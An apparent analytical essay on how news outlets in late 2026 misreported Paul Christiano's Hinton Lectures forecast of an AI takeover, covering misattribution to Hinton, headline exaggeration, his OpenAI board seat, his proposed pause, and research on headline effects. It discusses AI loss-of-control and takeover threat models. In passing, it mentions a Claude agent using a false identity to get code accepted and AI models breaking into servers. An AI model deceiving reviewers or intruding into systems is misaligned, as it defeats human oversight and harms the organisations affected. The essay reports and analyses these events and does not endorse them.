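When Hinton introduced Christiano, he told the audience that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Field reports that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to control it.

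Hinton said the central difficulty was that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want". He added that a system that gives answers people like may still not be pursuing the goals they intended. This criticism applies to RLHF, which Christiano co-invented, though Christiano would agree with it. Hinton compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", except that the gap in intelligence could be much larger.

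These remarks are about why people might lose control of AI. In Field's account, Hinton gave no odds and no date.

### Where the 18 months came from

Hinton did mention timeframes in a remark that Sanganee quotes in Danish. He said he had been saying that AI would become smarter than people, perhaps within 10 years, but then he went to "Paul's lectures", where Paul said it might happen within the next 18 months, "and that is frightening".

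The 18-month figure is Christiano's, and Hinton credited him with it in the same sentence in which he gave the longer timescale he had been using himself. Few of the journalists who covered the lectures attributed the figure as carefully.

Sanganee took the story from The Telegraph, which published its report on 12 November. Christiano spoke of six to 12 months on Monday and six to 18 months on Tuesday, so Hinton probably made the remark after Tuesday's lecture, no more than about two days before The Telegraph's report. Christiano had also used the longer period at the October press briefing, with Hinton beside him, but the lectures hadn't started then. It isn't clear whether Hinton was talking to The Telegraph or somebody else.

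Hinton summarized Christiano a little loosely. On Tuesday Christiano described a material risk of an AI takeover within 18 months, whereas Hinton spoke of AI becoming smarter than people. Hinton's version is closer to Christiano's October remark about AI that humanity would find very hard to defeat. Hinton also said "maybe", and he didn't predict anyone's death.

### What happened in Dublin

EU leaders met in Dublin on Friday 13 November, less than two days after Hinton's onstage conversation in Toronto. It was their first summit devoted to AI, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings as president of the European Council, had called it to discuss AI's opportunities and its effects on Europe's economies.

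The summit was largely about industrial policy, though readers of B.T. could easily have pictured a meeting about human extinction. The leaders had invited two outsiders to brief them, Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. Competitiveness came first on the agenda, and one of the main problems was a stalled plan for seven "gigafactories", large data centres with advanced processors. The leaders also added Ukraine to the programme after two American envoys flew in to meet President Zelenskiy.

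That afternoon, Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) summarized the discussion with Hinton and Mensch as one about how Europe could build an AI industry and develop the technology responsibly.

The next morning, the Irish Examiner published *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, in which Burne (2026) reported Hinton's own warning of what could happen if people cannot control AI. The headline gives no deadline. Hinton had used the word "toast" before, as Oliveto (2026) reported in August for the technology site SlashGear, in *Engineer Who Helped Create AI Says 'We're Toast'*.

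SlashGear ran a harsher headline than the Irish Examiner, saying "we're toast" if AI gets smarter than humans, which sounds as though smarter AI must be fatal. But SlashGear said only that AI could become dangerous if left unchecked and unregulated in its description for search engines. Outlets were therefore exaggerating Hinton's own warnings well before anyone confused them with Christiano's.

### Hinton's other deadlines

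The following week, Hinton gave an interview to Channel 4 News in Britain. Asked whether AI might really exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but weren't putting in nearly enough effort. He thought AI was close to being able to develop its own successors without human help. Kennedy doesn't quote him giving a date, even though he had heard Christiano's forecast only days before.

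Hinton had mentioned a short deadline of his own in September, after a closed meeting with US senators at the Capitol. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial Intelligence"), reported for the Greek edition of HuffPost that Hinton thought there was "one year perhaps" left to set limits on AI. That was how long he thought governments had to act, and the deadline could be a year away even if a disaster came much later or never.

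| When | Occasion | What Hinton said | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | After a meeting with US senators (Fourlis) | Time is running out to set limits on AI | Perhaps one year, for governments to act |
| 9–11 November | Hinton Lectures (Field) | Superintelligence is closer than he had believed, and nobody knows how to control it | None reported |
| By 12 November | Before the Dublin meeting (Sanganee) | AI may become smarter than people | 10 years (his own earlier figure), 18 months (credited to Christiano) |
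| 13–14 November | Around the Dublin meeting (Burne) | Humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI | None reported |
| Week of 16 November | Channel 4 News (Kennedy) | There is a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind | None reported |

### How "could" became "will" in Denmark

B.T. very likely took the figure of three years from The Telegraph. Sanganee linked to The Telegraph's article, whose web address refers to the "godfather of AI" warning ministers that AI "could kill", followed by "three years". B.T. kept the number and changed "could" to "will".

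B.T.'s Danish headline also changed the timing slightly. Christiano said "within" three years and thought there was already some risk in the first year, but "om tre år" normally means three years from now. Taken literally, the headline pointed to around November 2029.

So within two steps, Christiano's "high risk of an AI takeover" became a claim of certain death. He had also spoken of many people dying, whereas B.T.'s "us" could mean everyone.

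The text under the headline is much better. Sanganee explains that Hinton's warning starts from Christiano's lectures, and that countless people "may" lose their lives if AI first takes control. But the text never mentions the headline's three years. It gives figures of 10 years and 18 months instead, so readers can't tell where the headline's number came from.

The photograph makes this worse, because it shows Hinton and the caption quotes only the start of his remark, that AI will become smarter than people and that we really must worry. The quotation stops just before he mentions the 10 years and Christiano's name. Somebody who looked only at the top of the page would see Hinton's face, his words and a three-year deadline, with nothing to suggest that anyone else was involved.

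This is only partly a misattribution. According to Sanganee, Hinton was going to tell the leaders about Christiano's forecast, and people who pass on a warning because it frightens them are also warning others. But B.T. combined the two men's statements and then exaggerated the result. Its headline could fairly have said that a Nobel laureate was alarmed by a colleague's forecast of a possible AI takeover within three years.

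### One forecast, reported as two

Daily The Patriot comes closer to misattributing the warning outright. In its first sentence, Hinton warns that superintelligence might grow powerful enough to "threaten all of humanity in the next three years". Four paragraphs later, it mentions Christiano as someone who "has also warned" of a high risk in the next three years.

The word "also" suggests that two scientists had arrived at the same deadline separately. Hinton may well have repeated the three-year figure to a reporter, as he did with the 18-month figure. But the estimate would still have been Christiano's, and Hinton repeating it adds much less evidence than a second forecast would.

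An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of disaster, or odds of 1 to 19, and triples the odds for each independent expert who warns of it.

- After one forecast: 3 to 19, or about 14%
- After two independent forecasts: 9 to 19, or about 32%

This reader would end up more than twice as worried because the item presented one forecast as two. Hinton's alarm is still some evidence, since he knows the field and took Christiano seriously, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast he had worked out himself.

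The item also misreports Christiano, describing a high risk of AI "overtaking humans" where he said "takeover". AI could overtake people in ability and still do what they want, so the change removes the most important part of his warning. The headline is about "the end of humanity", which neither man had predicted within three years, though it does say "could". Unlike B.T., the item ends by reminding readers that these are potential risks and "not certain future events".

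Both outlets credited Christiano's number to Hinton, but neither credited him with Christiano's words. Futurism, by contrast, wrongly attributed a quotation, "dead or enslaved", to Christiano. A misattributed number is harder to trace than a quotation because it has no distinctive wording to search for.

### How Forbes Australia kept them apart

Field also covered both men and the three-year forecast. It begins the line under its headline by saying that Hinton "handed the microphone to Paul Christiano", so readers know straight away that there were two speakers. Field then quotes Christiano directly on the three-year forecast and puts his name under both large display quotations. It attributes the remarks about a five-year-old and a tough adult to Hinton.

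Field's article doesn't fully separate Christiano's statements from Hinton's. Field writes that "together they delivered an alarming warning", and attributes the description of RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure" to "the researchers". Presumably only one of them said it, but readers can't tell which. All three photographs include Hinton, and only one includes Christiano. Even so, anybody who read the article would know the forecast was Christiano's.

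Gibbs explained Hinton's role even more briefly. In her second Newsweek article, she refers to Christiano's "2026 Hinton Lectures" and later notes in a single clause that Hinton hosts the series.

### Why the names got mixed up

The name of the lecture series is a likely cause. Most famous lecture series are named after people who died long ago. The Gifford Lectures, for example, are named after Lord Gifford, a Scottish judge who died in 1887, so nobody assumes that he gave one. Hinton is alive, works on the same subject as the lecturer and was on stage. The organisers also put his name first. The AI Safety Foundation's description of the event for search engines names "Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton" as host before it names the lecturer.

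But the lectures' name can't be the whole explanation. Newsweek, Gizmodo and BetaKit all covered the Hinton Lectures and put Christiano first. Wells did too, and identified him as the speaker despite describing the series as "organized by" Hinton.

The Dublin meeting probably mattered more. B.T. and Daily The Patriot both open with Hinton's trip to see EU leaders and mention the Toronto lectures only as background. The journalists who worked from the lectures led with Christiano, except Field, who named both men from the start. For a European newspaper, a Nobel laureate about to address 27 governments is a bigger story than a talk in Canada, and Hinton was the link between the two. Once The Telegraph had told the story that way, an outlet retelling it would have had to restructure it to lead with Christiano.

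Hinton's fame must have helped too. Editors had been putting his nickname in headlines for months. In September, for example, Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) covered his argument that an AI system might develop subgoals that make it "want to get rid of people". By November, "godfather of AI warns" was almost a standard headline, and an editor would not have seen a need to check another one. Christiano has no nickname, and most of the headlines about him called him an OpenAI board member and left out his name.

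The nickname also makes it unclear what kind of authority Hinton has. Readers learn from it that he helped create the technology, which is true, but it can lead them to assume that any forecast printed beside it is his. B.T. used "Nobel-winning professor" in its headline, with much the same effect, and "The Godfather of AI" in the first line of the article.

These explanations are hard to separate because they all applied in the same week. The 2025 lectures would be a reasonable test, since Hinton was involved then too, but Owain Evans gave the talks and the EU had not yet held a summit on AI. If newspapers also credited Evans's warnings to Hinton, then Hinton's name and fame would seem more important than the Dublin summit in explaining the error.

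### What readers lose

Hinton is the expert on how neural networks learn and Christiano is the expert on alignment, so Christiano is probably the better person to ask how soon people might lose control of AI. Hinton seems to think so too, given how he reacted to the lectures. A headline that swaps the names encourages readers to trust the forecast because of Hinton's Nobel Prize, when Christiano's experience with the problem is the better reason.

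Their September estimates also differ, and neither matches the claim "AI will kill us in three years". Hinton called a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade "not unreasonable", while Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%.

The real news about Hinton was arguably that he had changed his mind. He had been telling people 10 years, but after listening to a younger specialist, he was frightened that it might be much less. Daily The Patriot left this out, and B.T. included it only in the quotation further down.

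The confusion could also hurt Hinton later. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reported that the Nvidia chief Jensen Huang attacked Hinton's past predictions in October and that Hinton answered him publicly. If people are still alive and in charge at the end of 2029, critics could cite B.T.'s headline as another wrong prediction by Hinton, although he never made it.

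## How did the coverage treat his OpenAI role and what he asked for?

Editors usually identified Christiano in headlines by his position at OpenAI, not by name. Ten of the news articles found so far are mainly about him, and six of their headlines use "OpenAI board member", or the French or Ukrainian equivalent. BetaKit used the more exact "OpenAI Foundation board member". The Polish headline of Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) roughly means "OpenAI's man warns: we could die because of AI". In the other two headlines, Newsweek's second article used "expert" and EconoTimes used his surname.

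### Is he an OpenAI board member?

Yes, in the sense most people mean, since the nonprofit on whose board he sits controls the company.

A commenter on that statement explained that the nonprofit's board appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Nine people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, sat on both boards. Only Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on the nonprofit's board alone. It would be pedantic to ask which board a headline meant for most of the directors, but it matters for Christiano because he has a vote only on the nonprofit's board.

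Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) wrongly reported on the day of the appointment that he was joining the boards of "both OpenAI and its nonprofit". The OpenAI Foundation had made him a non-voting observer at the company. Newsweek and Gizmodo used the short label in their headlines and mentioned the nonprofit in the text, which seems sensible.

Wilkins also mentioned the foundation in Futurism's first sentence, but then described Christiano as having "decision-making power at one of the top AI labs in the world". That is partly true. The safety committee can halt a release, and the nonprofit's board could in principle replace the people running the company. But by the commenter's count Christiano is one of 11 people on that board, so he would presumably need at least five others to agree. Another commenter pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models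 and using them internally, which halting a public release wouldn't prevent.

The label "OpenAI board member" is more misleading about whose opinion readers were getting. Patel told his audience that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, and Constantin said so directly below her headline. Christiano made a similar point on CNN, but no account of the Toronto lectures found so far quotes him saying it there. Someone who read only "warns OpenAI board member" might reasonably have thought that the board was worried, or that he had seen something alarming inside the company.

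Christiano may have drawn on inside information from OpenAI, but the reports don't say so. He published his 15% estimate for the next three years on the day the foundation announced his appointment, so he can't have formed it in board meetings. The evidence he cited in November, such as the results in mathematics, was mostly public.

Still, leaving out the seat would have been worse. Readers deserve to know when someone warning about AI helps oversee an AI company, because the role may bias him and because it makes the warning more newsworthy.

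No response from OpenAI to the lectures has turned up. Newsweek, Gizmodo and Futurism neither quote the company nor mention asking it for comment. The closest thing to a response is the foundation's September announcement, which praised Christiano as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. His worries didn't obviously conflict with the company's public position. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Altman had urged caution and that OpenAI was delaying its initial public offering of shares.

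### Why help a company you think is dangerous?

Dellinger wrote in Gizmodo that Christiano's remark about the AI accident makes you want to ask "why they are continuing to build the death machine". He asked "At what point do you pull the lever?", comparing Christiano's position to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which you can pull a lever to divert a runaway tram away from five people and towards one.

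Wilkins was harsher. He asked readers to imagine Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2* whose work leads to humanity's destruction, finding out what his work would do and going to the office anyway. Wilkins wrote that if researchers like Christiano believed their own warnings, they would spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls".

Christiano doesn't build OpenAI's models, and he had explained in September that he was joining because he thought the company could significantly reduce the risk. He wrote that he hoped to provide expertise to the safety committee "in a critical moment". Somebody who believes this can take the seat without hypocrisy, even if he is wrong about how much he can achieve. Resigning would reduce the risk only if OpenAI became safer without him or his departure persuaded other people to act.

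Dellinger also thought it fair to expect "more than warnings and promises to improve oversight". But Christiano had already told his Toronto audience that developers should slow down immediately, and Newsweek had reported this more than ten hours before Gizmodo's article appeared. Dellinger and Wilkins both accused him of not doing enough, but neither mentioned the slowdown, which was the main thing he wanted.

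People who commented under his September statement made better objections. One, a safety researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that such ties had led researchers, including both Christiano and the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The researcher saw the appointment as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly, and resigned from Constellation, an AI safety group where Christiano's ideas were influential.

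Another commenter defended a division of labour in which some people would advise powerful institutions from the inside, accepting that they could say less in public, and the rest would stay independent. Someone replied that it was crazy for the world to make people choose.

The November coverage is some evidence against the fear that Christiano would stop speaking openly about the risks, though outsiders can't know what he leaves unsaid. Two months after joining OpenAI, he warned on television of an AI takeover and told Patel that intruders had got into the company's systems. Commenters had already argued about whether he was softening his tone as a director, and one found the September statement stark compared with his earlier writing.

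They also raised the agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, in which he promised not to disparage the company. He had never mentioned it publicly, and one critic saw this as a reason to doubt that he would blow the whistle. Christiano replied with a detailed timeline, which the person who had passed on the criticism found pretty reasonable. He also said he owned no OpenAI equity, so he wouldn't gain if its share price rose.

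One commenter thought technical work at OpenAI was unethical but Christiano's role was defensible, because they trusted him to leave and explain why if he changed his mind. Dellinger's question about the lever is a good one here, since none of the reports mentions anything Christiano said would make him resign.

### Does alarm raise money?

As a second reason for caution, Dellinger wrote that some of the researchers issuing warnings work for nonprofits that need donations, and that "urgency can be a great fundraiser". He added that focusing only on this would perhaps be too cynical.

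The point applies to Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, and to the two other researchers Dellinger quoted. It might explain why people at such organisations lean towards alarming forecasts, or why donors keep funding the most alarmed ones. It is a weaker explanation for why Christiano became more worried, since he already ran the same nonprofit when he was more optimistic.

His other positions probably give him the opposite incentive, since a company director and government adviser has reasons to sound moderate. Telling AI developers to stop part of their work is also unlikely to please them. And knowing someone's motive doesn't show whether their forecast is correct. If it did, readers would also have to dismiss reassurances from people who sell AI.

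### What he asked for in Toronto

Gibbs covered the second and third lectures in her second Newsweek article. She reported that Christiano described AI going from relatively moderate effects to "superhuman" abilities in just a few months. He doubted that tests would reliably show in advance how such a system would behave, or that institutions could react in time.

Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance that within a year or two, AI progress would look risky enough for developers to want to slow down. He warned that they might not be able to: "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough." He therefore wanted developers to slow down immediately, until the infrastructure existed to slow down again later. He described this as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models", and Gibbs made clear that Christiano wasn't asking people to abandon AI.

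Competition makes this hard. Each company can tell itself that if it doesn't build the next model, someone else will, and Christiano warned of a "race to the bottom". He was especially worried that an adversary might already have the technology by the time the United States concluded that further development was unsafe. The United States would then have to either continue development it considered dangerous or stop while the other country went on. He called this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation.

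### The pause he proposed on the podcast

A week later he made a narrower request. According to Constantin, he said AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms, for both pre-training and reinforcement learning, until they can protect the algorithms from theft.

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers may soon need to slow down for safety.
2. Slowing down helps much less if a rival can steal the latest models or methods and race ahead.
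3. Security at the leading companies is too weak to prevent that.
4. Every improvement they make now is therefore one that a rival could soon have too.

For the third step, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. They had reached the messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms. If unskilled intruders can do that, a government's hackers presumably can too.

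Algorithms also spread without theft. Christiano said that algorithmic improvements "can be very loosely diffused even normally", and added, "I think they should stop that right now."

He estimated that fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12 months. He also gave superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers didn't slow down. On those estimates, a company that started improving its security today but kept improving its algorithms might not finish before superintelligence arrived.

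The usual objection to a pause is that it would let China catch up. Christiano answers that a lead that can be stolen isn't worth much, and he told Patel that carrying on with weak security was bad for US national security. His argument is persuasive about theft, but rivals could also make the same discoveries themselves. A pause by OpenAI and Anthropic alone would also give other developers up to a year to gain on them.

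Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he didn't say who was for or against it.

Mowshowitz summarised the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. Constantin and Patel mentioned only security. This could make a large difference to the length of the pause, because Christiano estimated how long it would take to fix security, but nobody knows how long solving alignment would take.

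### Who reported the proposals?

| Report | Description in the headline | What readers learn about his proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, Newsweek, 11 November | OpenAI board member | A passing mention of the need to be able to slow or stop AI |
| Scott, BetaKit, 11 November | OpenAI Foundation board member | Mainly about why progress may speed up |
| Gibbs, Newsweek, 12 November | Expert | Slow down now, and don't train bigger models until better safeguards exist |
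| Dellinger, Gizmodo, 12 November | OpenAI board member | Nothing |
| Wilkins, Futurism, 16 November | OpenAI board member | Nothing |
| Constantin, The Next Web, 17 November | OpenAI board member | Stop improving algorithms until security is better, with reasons and a timescale |
| CNN interview, as told by Hopkins | None (television) | The risk of theft, and how little outsiders can see of what companies build |

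Constantin covered Christiano's proposal best. She gave it in her second sentence, before any of the odds. The Next Web's description for search engines starts with Christiano saying that developers "should stop that right now", so even people who never opened the article could learn that he wanted something done. Patel had made the proposal easier to cover by spending about 24 of the podcast's 99 minutes on security and the case for a pause.

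Journalists who focused on the first lecture had fewer policy ideas to report, since Christiano left most of them for the third. But Gibbs's first article shows that Christiano had already raised the need for a way to slow or stop AI, and Wells reported his hope that governments would slow companies sharply. Dellinger and Wilkins could have included at least that much.

On CNN, Christiano said outsiders could see very little of what the companies were building, how secure they were or what would prevent an accident. According to Hopkins, Christiano also said that any developer that slows down to be safe gets overtaken by one that doesn't. Häggström wrote that weak security would make it harder to stop, even after developers had found a system to be dangerous.

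### Did anyone quote an expert who disagreed?

Newsweek's two articles and the coverage in Gizmodo and Futurism quote no expert who disagrees with Christiano. Dellinger quoted two other researchers, but both were also very worried. Readers could easily have thought that all experts agreed.

Dissenting experts were easy to find. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, had answered Jacob Coxon's similar warning in September with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He told readers not to worry about humanity dying out by 2030 and argued that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse. He also defended Coxon against personal attacks and complained that the media rarely separate what a speaker is in a position to know from speculation.

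Marcus's is the strongest expert dissent found, but it only partly applies to Christiano. Marcus was rejecting extinction, whereas Christiano forecast a loss of control, which people might survive. Marcus also thought Coxon had made some claims outside his expertise, which would be harder to say of Christiano, who has worked on alignment for over a decade. Marcus also wrote before the October results in mathematics that so alarmed Christiano.

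Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected more bluntly in September, two months before the lectures. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reported his view that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years are irresponsible and unscientific. Huang has a point about the science, since Christiano himself said his percentages didn't come from a precise model, but Nvidia makes its money from the AI boom.

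Marcus had addressed his article to Anderson Cooper by name. When Cooper interviewed Christiano in November, he did raise an opposing argument, but according to Hopkins it came from a chipmaker.

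## What do such headlines do to readers, and how could the claim be reported accurately?

Nobody seems to have studied how the coverage of Christiano's lectures affected its readers. A brief search found no experiment, no survey of the Toronto audience and no opinion poll taken after the lectures. The closest evidence comes from experiments on misleading headlines, warnings about AI, and predictions that AI will soon take people's jobs.

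### Does reading the article undo a bad headline?

Only partly, and many people never read the article. According to *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020, people passed on about three quarters of forwarded links without clicking on them first. They were especially likely to do this with extreme political content. (Some of them may have read the story elsewhere.)

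Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, studied people who did read on. They used headlines that were true but stressed a minor part of the story. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes how 51 Australian students read invented news stories, for example about burglaries, which had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over the long term. Half the students saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" and half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up". On a quiz afterwards, students with the misleading headlines scored 46% on average and the others 58%. (The magazine calls this "12 percent worse", but it is 12 percentage points, or about a fifth.)

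Gizmodo's headline for search results, which described a takeover as "months away", is much like the second burglary headline because it stresses a true but secondary detail.

The headlines distorted the students' conclusions less than they distorted their memories, at least for news. Readers of the news stories noticed the mismatch and corrected for it, according to a New Yorker article on the same research quoted in *How headlines sometimes matter* (Lumley, 2014). Readers of opinion pieces didn't correct for it, and after a headline suggesting that genetically modified foods are dangerous, they predicted far higher future health costs than the evidence in the piece warranted. This is a bad sign for the Christiano coverage, because Wells, Dellinger and Wilkins all mixed reporting with opinion.

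In a second experiment, 47 students saw crime stories in which the photograph showed one person and the headline was sometimes about another. They thought less of a victim whose photograph appeared beside a headline about the culprit. B.T. put Hinton's face next to Christiano's forecast. The experiment measured how much students liked a face, not whom they credited with a prediction, but it suggests that readers connect a headline with the person pictured beside it.

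These studies used small groups of students, and some later experiments did not find the effect on memory. I am more confident that a headline influences how people read everything below it.

Doubting a headline may not protect people for long either. Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, describes five experiments that Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues ran with Chinese participants. In one, 503 people rated health claims, some beginning with a word like "Shocking!" They believed those claims less than the plain versions at first, but 54 days later their belief in them had risen. The same rebound appeared in other experiments after two weeks, even when the researchers reminded people of the original wording. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, in which people remember the claim but forget why they distrusted it.

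Experiments on health claims suggest that a reader who dismissed "dead or enslaved" in November might partly believe it by January. But those experiments put the word "Shocking!" in front of true health claims, whereas "dead or enslaved" is the claim itself. They make delayed belief in AI headlines plausible, but they did not test it.

### Do warnings about AI catastrophe change people's minds?

Such headlines have a small effect on readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines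 in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could easily be chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

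Hoes and Gilardi's question about capability also mixed what AI can do with what it will do, because they asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They noticed this and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later studies.

The three studies mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from current harms from AI, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Gary Marcus had made a related complaint in September about "end-of-the-world fantasies". In one study, catastrophe headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction. The larger study that followed found no such drop. In all three, people remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

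There is no good evidence that catastrophe headlines distract the public. But the experiments didn't test politicians or editors, who have less time and space than survey participants. Participants also answered soon after seeing the headlines. The experiments took place two years before AI models broke into other organisations' servers, and readers may react more strongly now.

An evening on the subject can have a much bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports survey results from a Harvard event in March, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it.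 Of the self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it.

People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, as the 50% starting point shows, and there was no comparison group. Still, the format resembled that of the Hinton Lectures, and most newspaper readers are closer to the newcomers than to the experts.

The Harvard survey also shows how easily a condition gets dropped. Its 70% is a conditional estimate, like Christiano's coin flip, because the question was about extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from *unimpeded* AI development. The abstract includes this condition, but one sentence later it calls the 70% the probability of existential risk "from advanced AI". It is hardly surprising that journalists also omit the condition from headlines.

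### Does a shorter deadline frighten people more?

Surprisingly, a nearer date may not make readers more worried about losing jobs to AI. In an experiment with 2,440 American adults, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, some 2030 and some 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job losses or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

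UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that, of the forecast dates tested, only 2060 significantly raised people's worry about job loss. The researchers suggested that people may have found that date more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, an editor who changes "within three years" to "in one year" could make the warning less convincing as well as less accurate.

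There are two reasons to be careful with this survey. Losing a job is very different from losing control of the planet. The researchers also ran the survey in March 2024, when human-level AI by 2026 must have sounded far-fetched to most people, and a short deadline probably sounds more credible after the year readers have just had.

(The university's own article isn't a model of accuracy. A caption says a shorter timeline made workers slightly more worried, which is hard to square with the abstract, and refers to an "AI-takeover timeline" when the study was about jobs. Claims can become distorted before a journalist has touched them.)

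### How worried were people before the lectures?

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans surveyed were already concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that people were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm. Christiano's "AI accident" refers to harm that people did not intend, so many readers may have pictured the wrong danger.

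YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that in 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to have this worry, at 42% and 45%. The figure has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely moved among conservatives, at 44%. That doesn't look like a whole population reacting the same way to frightening news. Worried people also don't necessarily want to ban AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

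Journalists exaggerate polls too. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Futurism covered a Politico poll, possibly the same one, under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). People can see a risk without being terrified of it.

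Even a poll from December couldn't show how the Toronto coverage affected readers, because they had also heard about Coxon's resignation, the October results in mathematics and much else. Isolating the effect would take an inexpensive experiment in which researchers showed some people an accurate headline about the lecture and others one of the distorted versions, then asked both groups what Christiano had predicted.

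### Do alarming reports make people give up, or stop believing?

The best evidence here points against the worry that readers who are told AI will kill everyone in three years will see no point in doing anything. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a survey of 1,409 American adults by Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly one in three thought the world would end in their lifetime. Those who thought the end was near took global threats more seriously and were more willing to support extreme action against them, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

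Beliefs about the cause also matter. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces control the end of the world were less likely to support preventive measures. An AI takeover would be a human-made disaster, so expecting one should make people more likely to support prevention. But this was a survey and not an experiment, so it can't show that telling people the end is near makes them act. People inclined towards drastic action may also be inclined to expect drastic events.

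Such headlines may also fail to interest readers, which is different from making them despair. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, while jobs, relationships and mental health worked better. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Several of the authors work for advocacy groups, which have an interest in finding messages that work but also in promoting their own approach.

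Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from focus groups in July and August. The consultancy found that the most effective story began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are weak evidence, but the order makes sense because the Claude agent that set up a false identity to get its code accepted is probably easier for most readers to imagine than the end of human sovereignty.

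The other worry is that people will stop trusting experts when the deadline passes and nothing has happened. None of the studies here followed readers after a prediction failed. But some arithmetic shows why the original report's wording matters so much.

Suppose a reader splits their trust evenly between Christiano's forecast and a sceptic's forecast of zero risk. Three years pass without a takeover. The sceptic was certain of this outcome and Christiano gave it a probability of *s*, so the reader's trust in Christiano should fall from 50% to *s* ÷ (*s* + 1).

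| What the reader thought Christiano had predicted | Chance of three safe years if he was right | Trust in him afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A 15% risk, as in September | 85% | 46% |
| A coin flip, without the condition | 50% | 33% |
| AI "will" kill us | 0% | 0% |

If three years pass safely, a reader of the accurate version has only slight evidence against Christiano, while a reader of B.T.'s version has proof that he was wrong. If the reader also knew the condition on the coin-flip estimate, and developers hadn't raced ahead, the safe years wouldn't count against that estimate at all. Real people don't calculate like this, and many would call a 15% forecast wrong just because the event didn't happen. But Christiano's defenders could at least cite an accurate report.

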